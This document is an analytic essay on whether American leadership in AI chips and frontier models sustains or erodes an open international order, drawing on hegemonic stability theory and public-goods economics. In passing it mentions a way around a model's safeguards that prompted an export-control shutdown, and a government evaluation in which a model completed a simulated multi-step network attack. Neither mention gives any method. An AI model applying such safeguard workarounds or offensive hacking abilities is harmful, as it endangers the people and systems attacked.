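# Whether leadership in chips and frontier AI sustains or erodes a dominant power's international order

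## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and political scientists developed hegemonic stability theory in the 1970s to explain why countries trade and invest freely with one another in some periods and shut each other out in others. They argued that an open system is most likely to arise and last when one country much larger and more advanced than the rest supports it, as Britain did for much of the nineteenth century and the United States did after 1945.

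In late 2026 the United States has an advantage that the theory's founders did not consider. American companies design most of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), own most of the computing power those chips provide, and build the most capable AI models. Almost every government and large business wants these things, and few countries can make their own. Does this lead help the United States sustain an open international order, or does it erode that order?

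People who expect leadership in chips and AI to sustain the leader's international order point to what the leader can offer other countries. If American companies sell chips and access to models on good terms, other countries gain more by staying in the American order than by leaving it, so they put up with its rules. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong version of this belief in Washington, that the United States can "lock in" its advantages and turn them into lasting geopolitical power. The American AI Export Program has a similar logic. The US government brings companies together to offer foreign buyers a complete package of AI technology, with diplomatic and financial support.

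The opposite answer is that the same lead tempts a government to restrict and coerce. Whoever controls something that others cannot replace can withhold it, or threaten to, in order to win concessions on unrelated matters. Each use of that power gives the other side a reason to look for another supplier, and in time enough of them leave to erode the order. Goujon and colleagues, of the research firm Rhodium Group, are closer to this view. They call it hubris to assume that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology. One of their examples is Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Days after its launch in 2026, the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to a sudden shutdown under export controls, which require a government license before a technology may go to certain foreigners. Every user lost access, which caused a backlash from businesses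 and mid-sized powers.

Other countries can push back against the leader without leaving its order. Both answers start from the fact that other countries need the leader's chips and frontier AI. They differ on what the leader will do with that dependence and how easily the others can escape it.

### Orders, public goods and club goods

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state that is much larger and more advanced than its partners and can set and enforce rules for many of them. The standard example is the United States in 1945, when both its allies and its defeated enemies needed its loans.

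An international order is the set of rules and institutions through which states deal with one another. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the alliances of the late 1940s were parts of one such order. The Soviet bloc was another, though not an open one. In an open order, goods, capital and technology cross borders under shared rules with few restrictions. The World Trade Organization is broadly open in this sense, because its members promise to keep their tariffs under agreed ceilings and, with exceptions, to give one another equal terms.

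A public good is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A street lamp lights the way for neighbors who never paid for it, and the eradication of smallpox protects every country, including those that contributed nothing. Public goods are hard to finance because those who don't pay still benefit. According to the theory, a dominant power may find it worthwhile to pay for them alone.

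With a club good, such as an uncrowded private swimming pool, members also share a benefit without using it up, but they can exclude outsiders. The American satellite navigation system GPS provides a public good in its civilian signal, which anyone with a receiver can use, and a club good in its encrypted military signal, which the United States shares with allies. Unlike the supplier of a pure public good, the supplier of a club good can threaten to expel a member.

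### From chip design to a finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Producing one takes a long chain of work in several countries, starting with chip design. Engineers design a processor specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need, and another company manufactures it. Nvidia, an American firm, has roughly 90% of the market for these processors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). Its share of installed computing power is lower, at a little over 60%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. Google's chips are gaining quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, the American company that helps develop them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the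 second and third quarters of 2026. Because these competitors are also American, Nvidia could lose much of its market share without reducing the United States' share.

Turning a design into a chip requires lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies machines that use it. ASML is also the largest maker of chip equipment of any kind, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron complete the top five. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can do serious harm by withholding it, and ASML's machines are about as pure a case as exists. Euronews'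 *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (2026) reports that ASML warned in October 2026 that it would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

The machines go to fabrication plants, and Taiwan leads in fabrication. TSMC took 75% of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Production of leading AI chips is even more concentrated, since TSMC makes almost all of them. Its customers include Nvidia and its main American rivals.

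An AI processor calculates faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. Manufacturers get around this by stacking memory chips and mounting them right beside the processor, which is called high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sell most of it. They had 50% and 33% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10% of the wider memory market, up from 4% a year before, but it does not appear in the figures for high-bandwidth memory. Goujon and colleagues call its plans to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory unproven.

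Compute means finished chips, the data centers that house them, and the processing capacity they provide. Most of it is in the United States, where Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 is located. Electricity is the United States' weak point. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have more power available for AI data centers by 2030 than the United States and its main partners combined, though they add that Chinese AI hardware needs about two and a half times as much energy for the same work.

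Developers then train a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The best-known developers at the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. Goujon and colleagues used an index combining more than 50 tests of ability and found that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models followed three to fourteen months later.

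A developer can provide access to a finished model in two ways. It can keep the model closed, which means keeping the parameters secret and answering users' requests over the internet, and this lets it cut users off. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough compute can then run and adapt the model, and nobody can take it back. American companies lead in closed models, while Chinese developers are strongest in cheap open-weight models.

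The whole chain depends on minerals. Goujon and colleagues report that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. It refines nearly all of the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets, including those in chipmaking machines. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, an ingredient of the fiber-optic cable that AI data centers use in huge quantities. It restricted germanium exports in 2023 in response to American controls on chips.

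Goujon and colleagues score positions like these from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), based mostly on shares of world supply. Their "G7+" includes the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
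| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

The American score for semiconductors, barely above China's, covers equipment, materials and manufacturing but not chip design, where the United States is strongest. China's score for models combines test results with downloads of open-weight models, so it does not show that Chinese models are as capable as American ones.

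Even with those corrections, much of what is called American leadership in chips belongs to a coalition. The United States leads in design, data centers and frontier models. For the steps in between it relies on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and all of them rely on Chinese minerals. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as vulnerable to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but Goujon and colleagues judge it to be the only country with a credible path to doing nearly everything alone. American reliance on partners complicates the usual theory, in which a strong country supports an order, because here the order also supports the strong country. If Washington drove away the Dutch or the Taiwanese, it would damage its own lead as well as its alliances.

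### Companies hold most of the lead

The US government owns very little of this chain. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Among the leading developers, OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller firm, CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

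In the older cases behind the theory, the dominant state supported the order with tools it controlled directly, such as its navy, tariffs and treasury loans. With AI, Washington has to work through companies. It can forbid them to sell, or help them sell, as the export program does. It can also use other governments' desire to buy as leverage. In its 2025 trade agreement with the United States, for example, Malaysia committed to align with American export controls.

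A government can stop a sale with one regulation, but it needs money or compulsion to get a company to serve a poor country before a rich customer. This is harder when chips are short, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had become a binding limit on the growth of compute. It concluded that scarcity gives the United States both more leverage and more reason to be selective about where each chip goes. This somewhat supports the pessimistic answer. On the other side, companies want foreign customers and have good reason to resist rules that reduce their sales. But their government's quarrels still affect them, and JPMorganChase expects the success of AI companies to depend increasingly on the fortunes of their home country.

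### Leading a technology and leading an order

Leading in a technology means making something better than others can, or making what they cannot make at all. Market shares and test scores measure this well enough. A country leads an international order when other states follow rules that it sets, which requires size and the will to lead as well as good products. The Netherlands has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, but other states do not look to it for the rules of world trade. The United States in the 1920s had the world's largest industrial economy and was far ahead in making cars, yet it stayed out of the League of Nations.

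Whether an order lasts is also a separate question. Part of an order can collapse while its leader is well ahead in technology, and another part can outlive its original purpose. In 1971, when American companies dominated the computer industry, the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and within two years the system of fixed exchange rates it had sponsored was gone. The International Monetary Fund, founded to oversee those exchange rates, still exists.

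So Nvidia's 90% is evidence only about technology. For the lead to sustain an order, other countries must accept American rules because of it, and keep accepting them once they have alternatives. The second condition is hard to observe while alternatives are few. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, reportedly tried to sell small quantities to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Goujon and colleagues write that these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. This could reflect loyalty to the American order or just fear of losing American chips, and Goujon and colleagues expect American pressure to work less well if China can ever supply AI hardware on a large scale.

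## Why a dominant power might pay for an open order

Supporting an open order costs the leader money and can lose its government votes. The leader has to lend when other lenders want their money back, buy from countries that can't sell elsewhere, and put up with partners that contribute little. In *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s slump, the MIT economist Charles Kindleberger explained why a large state might do this anyway. Political scientists turned his explanation into a general theory and have argued since over how much of it is right.

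### What was missing in the 1930s

Kindleberger argued that the slump that began in 1929 spread so far and lasted so long because the world lacked a "benevolent hegemon", as Eichengreen and DeLong summarize his argument in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. Such a hegemon would be a dominant economy able and willing to take the interests of smaller countries into account. Britain could no longer muster the resources to play this role as it once had, and the United States, which had them, did not yet realize that the role had passed to it.

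Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, lists the functions that Kindleberger gave the leader. There were originally five, and the years around 1930 offer an example of each going wrong:

- Lending more in bad times. American investors cut their foreign lending in 1928, when Wall Street offered better returns, and cut it again as the slump deepened.
- Buying goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, while farm prices were collapsing around the world.
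- Helping to keep currencies stable. Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold in September 1931, and the pound lost about 30% of its dollar value by the end of the year.
- Acting as lender of last resort, which means making emergency loans to stop a panic. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, foreign central banks arranged a loan that ran out within days, and the panic spread to Germany and then to London.
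- Keeping trade open. By 1932 even Britain, the great free trader of the nineteenth century, had a general tariff.

Kindleberger later added two more functions, managing exchange rates and coordinating national monetary policies.

A stable world economy is a public good. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain why Kindleberger thought a world of only small and medium-sized states would fail to provide it. Each state knows its own contribution would hardly change the outcome, so each waits for the others and none acts. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

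Some economic historians instead blame the Depression of the 1930s on poor cooperation among several central banks and on debts and imbalances peculiar to the years after the First World War. If they are right, a few medium-sized powers could have prevented it by working together, without a dominant one.

### When one state pays for everyone

Kindleberger's reasoning came from Mancur Olson, an American economist who studied groups whose members all enjoy a benefit that only some of them pay for. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the benefit that it would pay the whole cost.

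Suppose that an emergency lending fund costs 100 and yields benefits of 300, which countries receive in proportion to the size of their economies. A state with 40% of the combined economy gains 120, which is 20 more than the fund costs, so it pays for the fund even if nobody else contributes. The other countries get 180 for nothing. If the same state's share falls to 25%, it would gain only 75 from spending 100, so it stops paying, and the countries together lose benefits worth three times the fund's cost.

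A state with share *s* of a total benefit *B* will pay the cost *C* alone if *sB* is greater than *C*. In the example, its share has to be above 100/300, or one third. A leader can fall below the threshold because its share shrinks or because the threshold rises. If the fund cost 130 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 43%, and the state with 40% would stop paying.

Whether a dominant power would pay for an open order alone depends partly on its share of the order's benefits, which need not match its share of any technology. A country could design nearly all the world's AI chips and still receive too small a share of the gains from open trade or stable finance to justify paying for them alone. Its chips might increase its stake in the order by making it richer, but that effect is indirect and depends on how large AI becomes relative to the rest of the economy.

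### A small group can take over

The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out that several states can together take the place of a single leader in this calculation. If the leader that has shrunk to 25% has a partner with 15%, the partner gains 45 from the fund and the two together gain 120, as much as the old leader gained alone. If the leader pays 60 and the partner pays 40, they come out 15 and 5 ahead. The two form a sufficient small group, the smallest set of states whose joint gain exceeds the cost.

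The partner did best by paying nothing while the leader was willing to pay for everything, but if the partner refused to pay now, the fund would end and the partner would lose 45.

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) goes further and argues that a dominant power's decline can leave the world better off, with a fairer distribution of the gains. To extend the example, suppose that countries could double the fund for another 100, which would add 200 to the total benefit. A lone leader with 40% would gain only 80 and refuse to pay. A leader with 25% and two partners with 15% each would gain 110 between them, enough to justify sharing the cost. The world's net benefit would then rise from 200 to 300.

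Cooperation is still not certain. If four states have 15% each, each would prefer that another volunteer. Even two willing states may fail to agree on how to split the surplus of 20. Snidal's argument refutes the claim that only a dominant power can do the job, but it doesn't show that a group will. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accept his conclusion but call his defense of it ill-founded and offer a different model to support it.

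Countries have sometimes upheld an international economic order together. According to Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, specialists have attributed the long life of the gold standard, under which countries fixed their currencies' value in gold, to Britain's dominance. But when the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed gold from the Bank of France and obtained more from Russia. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as leader of the world economy in the mid-1970s.

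### Leaders who give and leaders who collect

Snidal also objected that the theory had two versions. In the "benevolent" version, the leader pays and other states free-ride, while in the "coercive" version, the leader makes them contribute.

With the original numbers, a benevolent leader has a net gain of 20 and the others gain 180. A coercive leader that collects 90 from the others pays only 10 itself, so it gains 110 and they gain 90. If it collects 170, it gains 190 and they gain 10. The fund is the same in all three cases, so we can infer little from its existence alone about how much the followers like the order. Followers who gain 180 have a strong reason to stay, but those who gain 10 would leave for a slightly better offer.

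The two kinds of leader also decline differently. A benevolent leader stops paying for the order once its share of the benefit no longer covers the cost. A coercive leader that has shrunk to 25% can continue for as long as it can extract more than 25 from the others, so its leadership depends on its power to make them pay. Control over a technology that others need could extend that power long after the leader's economy has shrunk relative to theirs, but it could also make followers more eager to leave.

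The postwar economic record looks more like the benevolent version. By Webb and Krasner's figures, the American economy went from about 17 times the size of Japan's in 1953 to three and a half times in 1970, and from more than eight times the size of West Germany's to just under five times. Both countries were gaining on the United States, which continued to support the order. But they were also rebuilding after a war and would have closed some of the gap under almost any arrangement.

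### Open trade can exclude

Both versions treat the open order as a public good. This is the theory's weakest assumption, because a government can easily deny another country access to its market. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) cites China's and Russia's long efforts to join the World Trade Organization as evidence that members can keep outsiders from the benefits.

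Governments sometimes choose not to exclude others from a benefit. Under the most-favored-nation rule, a country that lowers a tariff for one member of the trading system has to lower it for all of them. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued that this rule creates a public good by design, since members share in concessions they did not bargain for. Large countries accept this because separate deals take a lot of negotiating. Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, and 100 would need 4,950. Stone and colleagues therefore treat exclusion as something states can achieve by spending resources on it. When exclusion takes few resources, the benefit works like a private good, and when it takes a great many, the benefit works like a public one.

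If a leader can easily exclude other states, it can charge them for membership, which weakens the case for a leader that pays for everyone. Easy exclusion also makes it less clear why a dominant state would want free trade at all. John Conybeare, another critic, argued that a very large economy gains from restricting trade, so a purely self-interested one would choose a tariff. When it taxes imports, foreign sellers have to cut their prices to keep its business, so they bear part of the tax.

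Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replies that the critics overstate their case. A dominant company often charges less than it could, because high prices would attract competitors. A dominant state that takes the long view can have a similar reason to hold back. Restraint also did not cost Britain very much. Gowa cites one estimate that Britain gave up at most 4% of its national income by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff. In another estimate, the immediate loss was about 0.5%, and Britain gained overall once other countries followed its example and cut their tariffs.

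She also defends the public-goods model as a useful simplification. Governments that can exclude one another from the benefits still have to guess what the others will do, and they often can't see whether a partner is cheating. Small groups, like cartels, have these problems too, so replacing one leader with three or four is harder than their small number would suggest.

Gowa herself objects that the theory neglects the politics of trade between states that have no government above them to protect them. Trade makes a partner richer, and a richer partner can afford a stronger army. Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin, the other founders of the theory, put more weight on security than Kindleberger did. They argued that a dominant state can accept openness because its lead is large enough that others can gain without endangering it.

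According to Webb and Krasner, the countries most deeply involved in the postwar open economy all belonged to the American alliance system. During the Cold War, Washington let its allies catch up economically but restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, even where American exporters lost business to European and Japanese competitors as a result. So a dominant power can lead an open order while restricting exports to a rival, at least when the rival starts outside that order. China, by contrast, has been a member of the World Trade Organization since 2001.

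### Cooperation after the leader declines

Even if an order needs a dominant power to set it up, it may not need one to continue. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argues that the theory of a single leader explains the supply of international regimes, meaning shared rules and procedures in a particular field, but ignores the demand for them. States want regimes because they make bargaining easier and other states' behavior more predictable. Keohane compares regimes to contracts between parties who expect to keep doing business, and notes that governments often bend or renegotiate the rules. He finds that the single-leader theory doesn't explain why regimes often change later than power does, or why the world had so many more of them in his own time than under British leadership.

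His book *After Hegemony* (1984) developed the argument that states can cooperate without a dominant power if they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep tariffs low. If one secretly raises its tariffs, it gains 5 in the first year, but then the other notices and retaliates, and both gain only 1 a year after that. After two years the cheat has gained 6, the same as if it had kept its tariffs low. After three years it has 7 instead of 9. If the other country takes two years to notice, however, the cheat doesn't fall behind until the fifth year. An institution that publishes tariffs and hears complaints makes cheating less attractive by shortening the time it takes to notice.

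Stone and colleagues built a formal model that combines this logic with Olson's. In each round, the largest state chooses a coalition and proposes how much its members should contribute, and the members decide whether to comply. Investing in institutions shortens the rounds, so members detect and punish cheating sooner. A very large leader tends to assemble a narrow coalition of heavy contributors and build institutions for it, while a smaller leader tends to settle for a broad coalition whose members contribute less. Participation therefore generally rises as the leader weakens, the reverse of what the simple theory predicts. Stone and colleagues describe hegemonic stability theory as "rather thoroughly discredited", but they keep its central idea that the distribution of power affects cooperation.

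In *After Victory* (2001), the Princeton political scientist John Ikenberry argued that a state that has just won a major war may build institutions while it is still strong because it knows its advantage will fade. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can reassure them by accepting rules that limit its own freedom, and in return they accept an order that favors it and may survive its decline. Over time they adapt their laws, budgets and armed forces to that order, which makes an alternative harder to build.

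The bargain depends on the leader having something to lose by breaking its promises. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without its partners' consent, and no institution prevented it. Washington faces even fewer constraints in AI. No agreement between governments guaranteed service to the foreign businesses that lost access to Fable 5 in 2026.

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, doubted that the United States had declined. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished the power to make another state do something from "structural power", the power to shape the conditions under which everyone operates, which came from control over security, production, finance and knowledge. She thought that counting only the output inside American borders missed much of this power, because American companies also controlled factories and technology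 abroad. Webb and Krasner draw on her work when they note that only the United States could both create money that foreigners wanted to hold and borrow heavily from foreigners in its own currency.

The dollar's position since then lends some support to Strange's argument. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* points out that the dollar is still the leading reserve currency, although the US share of world output has fallen from 35% in 1944. Chips and frontier models also fit her idea of power over knowledge and production well, especially since American companies design chips that Taiwanese factories make. But Strange blamed much of the disorder of the 1970s and 1980s on how the United States used its power. A country can also have the means to lead but not the will, as in 1930. The same commentary warns of a new "Kindleberger gap", in which the existing leader refuses to supply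 public goods and no other country is ready to replace it.

### How well the theory fits the record

Krasner made the first systematic test in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He divided the years since 1820 into six periods and compared the leading state's relative power in each with the openness of trade. His measures of power included income per person and shares of world trade and investment. He judged openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how much countries traded outside their own regions.

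| Period | Leading power | Trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain, declining | Closing somewhat | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining | Opening | No |
| 1918–1939 | United States, strong but not leading | Closing | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960–1976 | United States, declining | Opening | No |

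In *Problematic Lucidity*, Keohane (1997) counts only half of the six cases as support, although he credits the article with setting the agenda for years of research. The usual defense is that laws, habits and business interests formed under a dominant power can outlast its dominance, and that a new leader can be slow to take up its role. That is plausible for Britain after 1900 and for the United States after 1918. But Webb and Krasner concede that nobody had analyzed these delays systematically, and a theory that allows a delay of any length can explain almost any result.

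Webb and Krasner extended the comparison to the late 1980s and found that American power had fallen sharply until about 1970 and then leveled off. The American share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of rich economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970 and stayed there. The United States held half of the world's monetary reserves in 1950 and less than a sixth in 1970.

Webb and Krasner concluded that the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" to fit the version of the theory in which openness requires a hegemon and the United States was no longer one. Trade continued to grow faster than output, about 1.4 times as fast in both the 1970s and the 1980s. International bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985, and tariffs among industrial countries almost ceased to matter. Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Quotas and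 other non-tariff barriers covered 30% of the manufactured goods that OECD countries consumed in 1983, up from 20% in 1980, and exchange rates were less stable than before.

That is a substantial concession from Krasner, who helped to found the theory. He and Webb note that the theory could still hold if the United States remained a hegemon, though a weaker one. It kept its market open and provided emergency finance for indebted developing countries in the early 1980s, as Kindleberger wanted a leader to do in a crisis.

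Using data from 1850 to 1965, Mansfield measured how unevenly the major powers shared capabilities such as energy consumption and iron and steel production, on a scale from complete equality to one state having everything. He compared this concentration with the level of world trade one, three and five years later, allowing for wars and for growth in world output. Trade was highest when power was either highly concentrated or fairly evenly spread, and lowest in between. This fits Krasner's original argument better than it fits the popular version of the theory, because Krasner also expected openness in a world of many small states.

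Mansfield tested separately whether trade was higher when one state was dominant. The result depended on whose dates for dominance he used. Gilpin counts Britain as dominant until 1914, but Immanuel Wallerstein ends its dominance in 1873. With Gilpin's dates and a one-year delay, trade was higher under a dominant power, but a link at least that strong would appear by chance about 14% of the time if there were no real connection, or 8% after a statistical correction. Every factor in the model was statistically significant only with Gilpin's dates and a three-year delay. Only four observations came from the postwar American period. Mansfield calls his measure of power crude and says his model doesn't clearly show how concentrated power would cause trade.

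The newest test, *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), uses far more data, with 77,000 international agreements from 1800 to 2020. In its theory, countries prefer different policies, trade grows when policies are more alike, and a dominant power brings those policies into line. Malaysia's promise to align with American export controls is an example, though this alignment restricts trade. In the data, dominant powers spur treaty-making, and trade between two countries tends to grow after they sign treaties. In the podcast *How superpowers shape trade*, Phillips and Martin (2025) discuss a fall in treaty-signing over the past 15 years as sharp as those during the world wars.

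This is better evidence for a link between dominance and openness than the earlier tests produced, but the causes are still uncertain. Governments may sign treaties because they already expect more trade, and they may sign fewer today partly because so many old treaties remain in force. The mechanism also differs from Kindleberger's, since a state can get others to conform without paying for a public good.

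Researchers have only two dominant powers to study, however many treaties they count. *Hegemony and International Alignment* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) matches each of the two great waves of globalization with one leader, Britain and then the United States. Scholars built the theory by generalizing from these two cases, so the same cases can't independently confirm it. If every era had an even chance of being open regardless of the distribution of power, both eras would be open one time in four. Other conditions also favored openness in each era. Steamships and telegraphs cut the cost of trade in Britain's time, and fear of the Soviet Union gave America's allies a reason to cooperate.

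Two cases can count against a sweeping claim, and the growth of trade after 1970 counts against the claim that openness cannot survive a leader's relative decline. The two cases also allow a closer look at how leadership works. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Arab oil exporters tried to cut off supplies but failed because the United States could replace the lost oil from spare wells. They tried again and succeeded in 1973, when, as Webb and Krasner explain, the United States no longer had spare capacity. Other conditions had also changed, including world oil consumption, but the comparison suggests that a leader needs spare capacity to steady a market in a crisis. AI chips are scarce, so the United States has few to spare.

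## Which benefits of chips and AI other countries can share

Kindleberger's leader supplied loans, markets and stable currencies. A leader in chips and AI can offer other things, from processors to warnings about hackers, and other countries can share some of them much more easily than others. These goods differ in whether the supplier can keep outsiders from using them and whether one country's use leaves less for the rest. With a public good, the supplier can't keep outsiders out, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. With a club good, the supplier can keep outsiders out, but one country's use still leaves no less for the rest. With an ordinary private good, such as a barrel of oil, the supplier can keep outsiders out, and one country's use does leave less for the rest.

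### Chips, compute and closed models

An advanced chip is a private good. Its maker can refuse to sell it, a government can forbid the sale, and a processor running in Virginia can't also run in Nairobi. Rented compute is also a private good. Renting spreads access more widely, because a foreign customer can buy a few hours of use instead of a data center, but the cloud company can still close the account, and each hour of processor time goes to one customer.

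Access to a closed model is a club good when compute is plentiful and closer to a private good when compute is scarce. Answering a question doesn't wear out the model's parameters, but it takes processor time. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House objected, partly on security grounds. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials also believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. According to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, one source told the Wall Street Journal that more users could hamper the US government's use of the model.

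### Knowledge, warnings and repairs

Once a research paper is published, nobody can take it back. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Chinese developers built on it as freely as American ones. But researchers can choose not to publish their discoveries. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data. Publishing a model's parameters has the same effect as publishing a paper, so open-weight models, which China is strong in, are closer to public goods than anything the leading American labs sell.

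Technical standards become more useful as more people adopt them. An owner can open a standard to everyone, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a protocol for connecting models to other software, which OpenAI and Google then adopted. An owner can also tie a standard to a product. Nvidia's programming software is free to download, but Nvidia designed it for its own chips. A government can benefit from giving standards away. One stated aim of *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, the 2025 White House order behind the American export program, is for other countries to adopt American governance models, which would help "secure our continued technological dominance".

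A developer can refuse testers access to its model, but anyone, including other governments, can use test results once they are published. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that nobody was defending. But the United States has chosen to keep some testing secret. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities.

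Warnings work in much the same way. In June 2026, Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reported that American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials had publicly warned that AI was about to make hackers much more capable. Anyone could act on that warning, whereas the secret intelligence the five countries exchange is a club good.

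Fixes for software flaws are the most widely shared benefit. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users in rival countries can install the fix too. Rival countries also share records of flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted 2,099 flaws published over one year in Chinese companies' products and found 94% of them in the same international system that American companies use. The US government pays for much of this system. One of its agencies runs the main database, and another funds the numbering of flaws and lists those that attackers have used. In April 2025 the government renewed funding for the numbering only when the contract was about to expire.

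| Good | Can the supplier exclude outsiders? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Rented compute | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Access to closed frontier models | Yes | When compute is short | Club, or nearly private |
| Published research | No | No | Public |
| Technical standards | If the owner restricts them | No | Public or club |
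| Safety testing | Yes | Somewhat, since expert testers are few | Club, or nearly private |
| Findings of safety tests | Until publication | No | Public or club |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Until publication | No | Public or club |
| Repair of software flaws | Hardly, once the fix is out | No | Public, for users of that software |

The American lead is largest in goods that the United States can withhold. The original hegemonic stability theory explains why a leader would provide goods it can't charge for, which in AI are mainly information and software repairs. The leader can sell or refuse chips and model access, but it can also use them to produce public goods, as when a company with access to a closed model fixes software used worldwide.

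### Best efforts, weakest efforts and sums

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. In the usual case, contributions add up. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) builds on the work of the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who added two other cases. In a best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory discovers a vaccine, failed attempts elsewhere don't reduce its value. In a weakest-effort good, the smallest contribution determines the result. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest point however high the rest of the wall is.

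Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 3 and 1. The table shows how much of the good they get under each rule, and what happens if the leader doubles its effort or the weakest country raises its effort from 1 to 3.

| Efforts | Best effort | Sum | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 20, 3, 1 | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| 10, 3, 3 | 10 | 16 | 3 |

A dominant power can supply a best-effort good alone if it gains more from a discovery than the discovery costs, and other countries can wait for the result. Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory in London, supplied such a good in 2022 by publishing predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Other goods depend on the sum of all contributions, such as the number of serious flaws removed from the world's software. The leader can do a large part of this work, but other countries' contributions still add to the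 total.

With a weakest-effort good, more spending by the leader achieves nothing unless it raises the effort of the weakest contributor. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and vaccinating more people in the United States could not have ended the disease there. Containing a dangerous AI model is also a weakest-effort good. If ten developers can build a model that helps criminals break into hospital computer systems, and nine of them guard theirs, the tenth can undo their work by publishing its own.

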